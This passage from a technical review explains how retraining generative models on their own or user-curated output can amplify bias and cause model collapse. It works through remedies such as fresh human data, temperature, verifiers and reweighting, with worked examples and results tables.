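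In that case, Taori and Hashimoto's theorem limits amplification to (*m* + *k*)/*m* × δ, which is the one-round error δ divided by the human share α. If δ stays fixed, human data limits the amplification but doesn't eliminate it. If δ shrinks as the archive grows, the limit on later amplification can shrink too, although old errors still take time to dilute.

Real models fall between these cases because developers often sharpen their output with a temperature below 1. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, studied a loop with accumulating data in which each model learns its training set up to a small error and then samples at a chosen temperature. With enough human data, the loop settles near a balance point where

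archive = weighted average of the human distribution and the sharpened output,

with weights equal to their shares of each new batch. For two labels, a temperature *T* raises the odds to the power 1/*T*. The exaggerating tagger used earlier, with its power of 1.1, is therefore the same as a perfect learner sampling at a temperature of about 0.91. The table applies the balance equation to the nurse example when people supply half the new labels, two-thirds of them "nurse".

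| Temperature | "Nurse" share in the archive | "Nurse" share in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 0.91 | 68.3% | 69.9% |
| 0.7 | 74.4% | 82.1% |
| 0.5 | 80.6% | 94.5% |
| 0 | 83.3% | 100% |

More rounds of retraining don't change these figures. A developer could lower them by sampling at a higher temperature or by raising the human share, but only a temperature of 1 removes the exaggeration completely.

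Marchi and colleagues also show why rare cases need so much human data. Their guarantee requires the ratio of human to synthetic data, multiplied by the probability of the rarest outcome, to exceed the largest training error on any outcome. If the ratio is one to one and the rarest word has a probability of one in a million, the model's error on every word must be below one in a million. Less human data might still be enough in practice, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

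### When users choose which outputs survive

Both theories assume that model outputs enter the training set unselected, but people usually post the ones they like. The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for each prompt, and users ask for a larger version of their favourite. JourneyDB, a public dataset, collected only those enlarged pictures.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out the effect of this curation. In each round the model produces *K* candidates, and a user picks one with probability proportional to e^*r*, where *r* is a score for how much users like it. The next model learns the distribution of the picked outputs perfectly. If each model trains only on picked outputs, the average of e^*r* rises every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^*r*.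 The average stops rising only when every output has the same score, the highest that the first model could reach.

Suppose a model draws in two styles equally often, and users who see one picture of each choose the first style 60% of the time. If users choose between random pairs and the next model trains only on the pictures they choose, the first style's share *s* becomes *s* + 0.2*s*(1 − *s*). It rises from 50% to 55% after one round, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty. A mild preference removes nearly all the variety, even though each model learns perfectly from unlimited data. The users' preference causes this collapse by pushing steadily in one direction, as the exaggerating tagger did.

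Ferbach and colleagues compare repeated retraining on outputs that users have selected to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training stage that moves a model towards answers people prefer while penalising departures from the starting model. When users choose from very many candidates, *t* rounds of curation have the same effect as one stage of this training with a penalty of strength 1/*t*. The effective penalty therefore weakens with each round, even though nobody set out to train the model on preferences.

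Fresh human data limits the drift toward the preferred style but doesn't eliminate it. If human pictures use the two styles equally and make up half of each training set, the preferred style settles at 55%. If they make up a fifth, it settles at 67.5%. Ferbach and colleagues proved a general limit for cases where the ratio of curated to human data is below 1/(*K* − 1). With four candidates, as on Midjourney, that means curated pictures must be less than a quarter of the training set. A loop can also stay stable outside the range their proof covers, as in the example with two candidates.

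Researchers tested filtering on a generator of small pictures in ten categories. When they selected for aeroplanes, the generator drew almost nothing else within ten rounds. In another test, they selected pictures that a classifier identified with high confidence, whatever the category. The categories still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. A filter that seems neutral can therefore introduce a skew. When two-thirds of each training set consisted of real pictures, the categories stayed roughly even, while average confidence rose and then levelled off.

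What models show users may also change their tastes. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let simulated users' preferences move towards the model's output after each round. With no real data, aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% of the pictures in 20 rounds when users initially preferred them, and cats took over when users initially preferred cats. With 90% real data, the categories stayed close to even in both cases. The preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the output in each round, so selection probably caused most of the takeover, rather than changing tastes.

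The choice of human data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues ran a simulation in which pictures of frogs, horses, ships and trucks cost 25 to 30 times as much as the cheapest pictures. They tried to keep each of these four categories above 8% of the output.

| Real data in each training set | Protected categories after 20 rounds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, spread evenly over categories | 5.9% to 7.7% | 41,000 |
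| 80%, spread evenly | 9.7% to 11.3% | 65,600 |
| 33%, chosen to protect the four categories | 8.4% to 11.3% | 44,043 |

The targeted set met the goal with much less real data and at two-thirds of the cost of the 80% set, but someone had to decide in advance which categories to protect. The real data also never changes in this model, whereas people whose tastes have shifted would probably make different pictures themselves.

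Malicious selection is harder to counter. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a similar image generator when some users selected outputs to misdirect it.

### When checking the outputs helps

Developers also filter synthetic data on purpose, using a verifier (a person or program that accepts or rejects each example). Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good the verifier has to be. In their theory a generator labels examples as one of two classes and gets a share *e* of them wrong. The verifier keeps a share φ of the correct labels and ψ of the wrong ones, so the filtered set contains correct and wrong labels in the ratio (1 − *e*)φ to *e*ψ. Correct labels are in the majority as long as

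*e* < φ/(φ + ψ).

With unlimited data, and under certain conditions on how the classes are distributed, a classifier trained on the filtered set becomes perfectly accurate if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below a threshold. Above that threshold, it learns the opposite of the correct labels. Without a verifier, the threshold is 50%. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 75%, so even a poor verifier can make a poor generator's data usable for training. With real, finite datasets, the change from success to failure is more gradual.

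In one experiment, a small network calculated the eigenvalues of 5-by-5 matrices, which a program can easily check. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of the matrices. When it generated 50 answers, at least one was that close for 60.4% of the matrices, but the network could not identify the good answers, and the one it rated most probable was no more accurate than its first answer. A new network trained on 10 million of its unchecked answers did worse than the original, while training on perfectly checked answers nearly doubled the accuracy.

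Choosing a verifier is harder for text. Feng and colleagues had a fine-tuned Llama-2 write news summaries, then trained new models on selected ones. Selecting summaries by comparing them with human-written ones worked best. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 but selected them hardly better than chance, while models trained on Llama-2's selection of its own summaries beat the original generator. A model's skill at a task is therefore a poor guide to its value as a verifier. The experiment covered only one round of training, so it doesn't show what repeated filtering would do.

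Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, examined repeated filtering without fresh human data. They proved that in linear regression, the model eventually converges to the verifier's estimate of the truth. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges, but not the estimate it reaches. Early rounds can still improve the model a lot. After 40 filtered rounds, an image generator that started with 500 real images of digits produced pictures that looked about as good as those of a generator trained on all 60,000. If the verifier is biased, though, the gains level off and may reverse as the model takes on the verifier's bias.

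### Verifiers that know only part of the world

A hospital or bank might check synthetic data only against its own records. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that a verifier limited in this way rejects valid examples that are unlike those records, which removes the tail of the distribution. They start from a result by Kazdan and colleagues for a bell curve refitted to accumulated data. When each generation adds 100 examples without selection, the variance settles on average at 98% of its original value. Qiao and colleagues prove that if the verifier keeps only the outputs closest to a fixed target, the mean moves to that target and the variance falls to zero, even though the original data stays in the set.

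The variance shrinks as a power of the number of rounds, quickly at first and then slowly. In the simplest case, the target is already the centre of the curve, the verifier keeps the quarter of outputs closest to it, and each round adds as many accepted outputs as there were original examples. With large batches, the calculated variance is 10% of the original after ten rounds and 1.2% after a hundred. Accumulation alone doesn't protect a model from a narrow filter, because the accepted outputs have so little variety that they mostly dilute the original data.

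The researchers also trained diffusion models on pictures for ten rounds. Ten parties each held a skewed selection of real pictures, and a filter kept a quarter of the generated ones. The table compares three existing filters with random selection and with the researchers' remedy, in which the parties jointly build a shared reference without exchanging their pictures. A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is better. Recall runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the generated pictures cover more of the variety in the real ones.

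| Which pictures the filter keeps | CIFAR-10: FID, recall | STL-10: FID, recall | CelebA: FID, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 106, 0.48 | 95, 0.53 | 96, 0.28 |
| Those nearest the centres of clusters | 102, 0.40 | 89, 0.53 | 87, 0.48 |
| Those nearest the average real picture | 116, 0.35 | 111, 0.58 | 87, 0.46 |
| A set matching the real pictures' variation | 115, 0.47 | 131, 0.55 | 92, 0.51 |
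| Those favoured by the shared reference | 71, 0.58 | 65, 0.71 | 69, 0.71 |

On CIFAR-10, all three ordinary filters reduced variety compared with random selection, as the theory predicts. On STL-10, two of them made FID worse but slightly increased recall, and on the celebrity faces all three did better than random selection on both measures. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces are so alike in structure that even a skewed reference captures their basic features. The filters also helped on CIFAR-10 when every party's reference was representative. A narrow reference can clearly do harm, but the amount of harm depends on what the reference leaves out.

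### Where the remedies conflict

No remedy addresses every cause of both failures, and some of them interfere with one another.

| Remedy | Effect on collapse | Effect on a skew | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fresh human data | Prevents total loss of variety in most of these models | Limits loop amplification | Passes on any bias in the human data |
| Correcting new human data | Little direct effect | Gradually removes an inherited bias | Old synthetic copies slow the change |
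| Sampling at temperature 1 | Slows the loss of rare outputs | Removes exaggeration caused by decoding | More errors in single answers |
| Filtering with a verifier | Removes bad examples | Moves the model towards the verifier's views | A narrow verifier removes the tail |
| Reweighting groups | Can speed up chance losses | Reduces the chosen skew | Fewer effective examples |

Reweighting gives examples from an under-represented group more influence in training. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures show women doctors and a developer wants them to count for half. Each must then count five times, and each of the other 900 only 0.56 times. These unequal weights reduce precision, which statisticians measure with the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 360, so an average over the weighted pictures is about as noisy as one over 360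 equally weighted pictures. Sampling error causes the chance loss of variety, so correcting for bias this way can speed up collapse when data is scarce. Collecting more pictures of women doctors would avoid this loss of precision.

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) studies loops in which each round of training uses a new human sample and the latest model's output, and discards older data. It finds that weighting every example equally is never optimal. When the two samples are the same size, the best weight for the human sample is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Synthetic data is useful here because it carries information from earlier human samples that the developer no longer has.

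It can also carry a bias. Take the average of a bell curve with a known spread, and let *w* be the weight on the human sample and *k* the number of synthetic examples for each human one. Once the loop settles, the squared random error, relative to using the new human sample alone, is

(*w*² + (1 − *w*)²/*k*) / (1 − (1 − *w*)²).

If the way the model generates output also shifts the average by a fixed amount δ each round, the lasting bias is δ(1 − *w*)/*w*.

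| Synthetic examples per human one | Weight on human data | Squared random error | Lasting bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None used | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, all examples equal | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.0δ |
| 1, best weight for random error | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.6δ |
| 10, all examples equal | 0.09 | 0.52 | 10δ |
| 10, best weight for random error | 0.27 | 0.27 | 2.7δ |

With ten synthetic examples per human one, the best weight cuts the squared random error by almost three-quarters but leaves a bias of 2.7 times the one-round shift, δ. Discarding the synthetic data removes that bias but restores all the random error. The better choice depends on the size of δ, which He and colleagues don't account for in their weights.

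Filtering for correct answers can also leave the wrong proportions. Suppose people label 500 pictures of healthcare workers, two-thirds of which show nurses, and the tagger that always picks the most likely label calls another 500 with the same mix all nurses. A perfect verifier rejects the 167 pictures in which the tagger mislabelled a doctor. The remaining labels are all correct, but 80% of them are "nurse", only slightly below the 83% before filtering. The developer would have to relabel the rejected pictures instead of discarding them to restore the true share.

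Developers who try to remove all synthetic text face a similar problem. Visokay and colleagues' main detector wrongly flagged pages that mix English with another language as synthetic about six times as often as English-only pages. A developer who discarded every flagged page would lose a much larger share of the mixed-language human writing than of the English-only writing. The filter would remove some of the text that contributes to collapse, but skew the remaining human data towards people who write only in English.

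## How researchers relate the two problems

Researchers disagree about whether bias amplification and model collapse are one problem or two, partly because the ideas come from different fields. Fairness researchers studied systems whose decisions shape their own data, while researchers who build image and text generators studied models that learn from their own output. Each group measures problems in its own way and can overlook the failure the other worries about.

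### From police patrols to scraped data

Predictive policing software uses crime records to direct patrols. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explained why such software can keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. Officers record crimes where they patrol, and the software then uses those records to send more patrols there.

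Suppose patrols visit two neighbourhoods in proportion to their recorded crimes, which start at 100 each. A patrol finds a crime on 11% of visits to the first neighbourhood and 10% of visits to the second, so equal patrols would produce 52% of the records in the first. But because patrols follow past records, the first has about 1,260 records by the time the second has 1,000, or 56% of the total, and its share keeps rising towards 100%. If the two rates were equal, the split would settle at a level that depends mostly on chance in the early visits. So in this older problem, both a consistent difference and pure chance can skew the records. Including crimes reported by residents weakens the feedback loop but doesn't remove it, much as fresh human labels do for a tagger that exaggerates.

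Recommender systems have a similar problem. Taori and Hashimoto cite research showing that systems built only for accuracy can crowd out minority users, who then leave. They note that on a recommendation site, people give all the ratings but the system chooses what they see, whereas in their own photo-tagging loop, the photos stay the same and the model supplies some of the labels. Their work connected this research to earlier measurements of one-round amplification, such as Zhao and colleagues' study of cooking pictures.

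Research on collapse grew out of image generation. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2023) then tested language models on logic expressions, because a program can check whether an expression is correct. The models' output stayed correct over the generations but became less varied. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* started from a different field, the study of human culture, and applied iterated learning to models that learn from one another.

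Research on fairness and research on model collapse came together in 2024, when Wyllie and colleagues published their study of unfairness in chains of models. Two of its three authors, Shumailov and Papernot, also worked on the best-known paper on collapse.

### What the usual measurements miss

Fairness researchers usually track a skew they specified in advance, while collapse researchers track average error or overall variety. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, are typical of collapse researchers. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models and retrained them on their pooled output for ten rounds. A single model did best at first, but the group of four had the lowest average perplexity on human-written articles over all ten rounds.

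Perplexity barely changes when a skew affects few words. Suppose one token in a thousand is a choice between "nurse" and "doctor", and people choose "nurse" two-thirds of the time. If a model that used to match that rate now picks "nurse" 90% of the time, its average loss rises by about 0.0003 bits per token, which would raise a perplexity of 32 to 32.006. No one would notice that change on a graph, although the model now picks "doctor" less than a third as often as people do.

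Conversely, a bias statistic can miss a decline in quality. The share of "nurse" labels can stay at two-thirds while the pictures degrade into noise, and the gap between two groups can close because the model now performs badly on both.

### Is bias amplification a kind of collapse?

One argument for treating bias amplification as part of model collapse is that repeated retraining removes rare cases first. Minorities and their ways of speaking are often rare in training data, so retraining tends to remove them early and increase the majority's share, which amplifies bias.

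Shumailov and colleagues support the first step with their proof about finite samples, and argue that tasks that depend on the tail need real human data. Schaeffer and colleagues link the loss of tail data to minorities, writing that it "can disproportionately affect marginalized groups". Proskurina and colleagues also group the two problems together by naming the one they study "fairness collapse", though they call it "a distinct early-stage failure mode".

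The second step is the weakest, because many groups that fairness researchers study aren't rare. Women are about half the population, and doctors are a third of the workers in the nurse example. Sampling error would take thousands of generations to remove a group that large from a large dataset. The last step also has a problem, because sampling error doesn't change a group's share on average.

The argument is stronger when applied to changes within a small group. Suppose a community writes 1% of a corpus in its own dialect, and the corpus contains a certain majority word 100 times and its dialect counterpart once. After ten generations of replacement, the majority word almost certainly survives, but the dialect word has only about a 16% chance of surviving, by the formula from Suresh and colleagues. The dialect still makes up 1% of the text on average, but with a much smaller vocabulary.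 The community's members could appear as often as before but in a more stereotyped way, so collapse would have caused a bias that wouldn't show up in a simple count of the group.

This version still doesn't cover every case. The tagger exaggerates the nurses' majority even with unlimited data, when chance removes no rare cases.

### Separate mechanisms, separate remedies

Papers on retraining often list the two failures side by side. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, name model collapse, divergence and bias amplification as possible results of the same retraining loop. Ze Wang and colleagues, who ran the GPT-2 news experiment, claim that the two failures have "fundamentally different underlying mechanisms".

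Researchers who distinguish the two problems give a sufficient condition for each. Bias grows if training steps push a model towards its existing bias, and collapse can occur if each generation learns from a finite sample. Either condition can hold without the other, so these researchers conclude that a remedy for sampling error may have no effect on the bias.

But a sufficient cause isn't necessarily the only one. A steady push in one direction can also destroy variety, as it does when the exaggerating tagger ends up with a single label. Ze Wang and colleagues acknowledge that sampling error also contributes to bias. Each mechanism can therefore contribute to both problems, and the neuron counts discussed earlier don't distinguish the two mechanisms.

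The claim about remedies has better support. Wei and Zhang analysed loops in which some users deliberately select bad outputs, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*. They proved that in the long run, the model's average score with ordinary users is at least

score of the real data + φ(1 + λ)*C*.

Here φ is the share of malicious users, λ is the number of synthetic examples per real one, and *C* is the lowest covariance between what malicious and ordinary users like. If their tastes conflict, *C* is negative and the guaranteed score falls below that of the real data. With 20% malicious users, the drop is 0.4 times the size of *C* when half the data is real, and the full size of *C* when a fifth is. The true score may be higher than the guarantee, but the result shows why human data that preserves variety may not cancel a bias in one direction.

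Research on a related problem shows how an experiment could separate two failures. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, studied variable screening, a step before training in which software picks the most useful variables out of thousands. If an earlier model supplied the labels, the software ranks variables by how well they predict those labels and may discard ones that matter in reality.

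Zhang and Chen tested this on a dataset with 71 samples and 4,088 gene measurements. After each round of screening, they fitted one model to the real labels and another to the machine-made ones. Choosing the wrong variables could harm both models, but wrong labels could harm only the second. The first model's error grew over the generations, so bad screening did harm on its own. They describe this failure as distinct from collapse, but say it can come before collapse and make it worse. Bias amplification and collapse could have the same relationship. To test that, researchers would need to repair one in each generation while leaving the other in place.

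### Models that change their own future data

Another group of researchers treats both failures as examples of performative prediction, a theory that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced in 2020. It covers any model whose use changes the data it is later applied to. For example, a bank that charges higher interest to people its model rates as risky may cause some of them to default. The blog post *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions* (2021) explains that developers fit a model to data from before its release, but its performance depends on the data that follow.

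The theory writes θ for the model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that model. The performative risk is

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data drawn from *D*(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that it produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. Repeated retraining leads to a stable model if changes in the model affect the data weakly enough and the loss function meets certain conditions.

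The nurse example fits this theory. Suppose each training set is new, people supply a share α of its labels, and a perfect sampler supplies the rest. If the sampler's share of "nurse" is off by ten points, the next training set is off by 10 × (1 − α) points, so the error shrinks towards zero as long as people supply some of the labels. If they supply none, every share is stable, so nothing corrects chance errors and the labels gradually lose variety.

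A stable model can still be badly biased. The tagger that always picks the likeliest label labels every worker a nurse, both before and after each retraining. Its predictions match about 67% of the human labels. If it supplies half of all labels, they match about 83% of the mixed set, because they always match the labels it supplied. Minimising performative risk can therefore favour a model that makes the data match its predictions. To detect the bias, a developer needs a separate reference, such as the original human labels.

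Because the theory is general, it is useful for loops that involve several models or changing users. Zhang, Wei and Zhang analysed two models that train on each other's output, such as an image generator and a captioning model. Under standard conditions on the loss, both models settle at a stable point if enough of their data is real. More selection by users always improves a single model's fit to their preferences, but it can worsen the fit when two models train on each other's output.

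Taori and Hashimoto explain that realistic experiments are hard to design when a theory lets data react to a model in any way. Most studies have used simple simulated data, such as loan applications. Taori and Hashimoto restricted their own theory to a mix of human and model labels so they could test it on real images and text.

Wyllie and colleagues also use one general category, model-induced distribution shift. They associate it with model collapse in generative models, and with performative prediction or unfairness loops in classifiers. Bias amplification and model collapse can both fit this category, since both can arise when a model changes its future data, but they may still have different causes and remedies. Amplification within a single round of training falls outside the category because it needs no feedback.

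Yaxuan Wang and colleagues tested a loop of this kind on language models in 2026. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning news articles, then trained the same model for three more rounds. In each round they reduced the left-leaning share of the data, to imitate left-leaning readers abandoning a model that serves them badly. One run used articles the model had written, and a control run used real ones. The table shows how the models continued a balanced set of test articles.

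| Model | Right-leaning continuations | Text quality (0 to 3) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 55.9% | 2.54 | 58.2% |
| After three rounds of real articles | 59.8% | 2.58 | 58.4% |
| After three rounds of its own articles | 71.4% | 2.25 | 56.5% |

In the researchers' experiments, bias grew as quality fell, and synthetic text accounted for most of both changes. On maths problems, however, the accuracy gap between easy and hard questions tended to narrow. The researchers set the rate at which readers left, so the results show how departures might affect a model but not whether real users would leave.

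### Is the first model the bigger problem?

A sceptic could accept that retraining loops amplify bias and still think these loops matter less than biased human data and the way developers build models. Schaeffer and colleagues come closest to this position. They argue that fear of catastrophic collapse has drawn attention away from likelier harms, including losses of diversity "happening now". Their argument is mainly about collapse, but several results support a similar view of bias.

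In the imSitu experiment, most of the increase in gender skew came from the first model, before any feedback. Training after the pre-training stage reversed the direction of OLMo's gender bias within a single release. Taori and Hashimoto's theorem also implies that feedback plays a modest role when most new data comes from humans. If 35% of new material is synthetic, as Dolezal and colleagues estimated for new websites, total amplification is at most 1/0.65, or about 1.5, times the one-round error. Feedback would then add at most about half as much as the first model could add alone.

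The argument is weakest in assuming that these conditions will last. The limit rises with the synthetic share, and the theorem doesn't cover models that create the content themselves. Feedback in the imSitu experiment also had little room to increase the skew. In Yaxuan Wang and colleagues' experiment, three rounds of training on synthetic text increased the model's lean by almost 12 points more than training on real text did. That difference is about twice the model's original lean of 6 points.

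The theorem also makes it hard to rank the two causes, because it multiplies the one-round error by a factor for the feedback loop. Halving the first model's error halves the limit on the error in every later round, so even a developer who is mainly worried about feedback has good reason to fix the data and the model first.

### Disagreements about words and about facts

Some of these disputes disappear once researchers define their terms. Whether a growing skew counts as collapse depends on how collapse is defined, and whether bias grew in GPT-2's centre-only run depends on what it is compared with.

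Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that researchers report a "model collapse profile", which lists the ways a model has worsened. If the profile also included a few bias statistics, each with its reference, readers could apply their own definitions.

Whether real retraining loops push models in a constant direction is an empirical question. GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B moved to the right politically, but Kovač and colleagues found a pull to the left in other models. Users who consistently prefer one style do push in a constant direction, although Zhang, Wei and Zhang's result suggests that interactions between models can weaken or reverse the effect.

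How strongly models push the whole web in one direction depends partly on how alike they are. Suppose ten equally popular models each shift a skew by one point per generation. The combined shift is a full point if they all push the same way, but typically only about 0.3 points if each is independently as likely to push one way as the other. Hodel and West cite research finding that today's large models produce broadly similar output, which makes a shared push more plausible.

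Researchers could measure bias amplification by tracking one bias statistic across successive models from several developers and in human writing from the same years. If the statistic drifted in the models but not in the human writing, that would suggest the cause was either retraining on model output or a change in how developers train. Comparing models trained with and without synthetic web text would help distinguish these two causes. Comparing models with human writing will become harder as more people write with chatbots, because their text may then carry the same bias.
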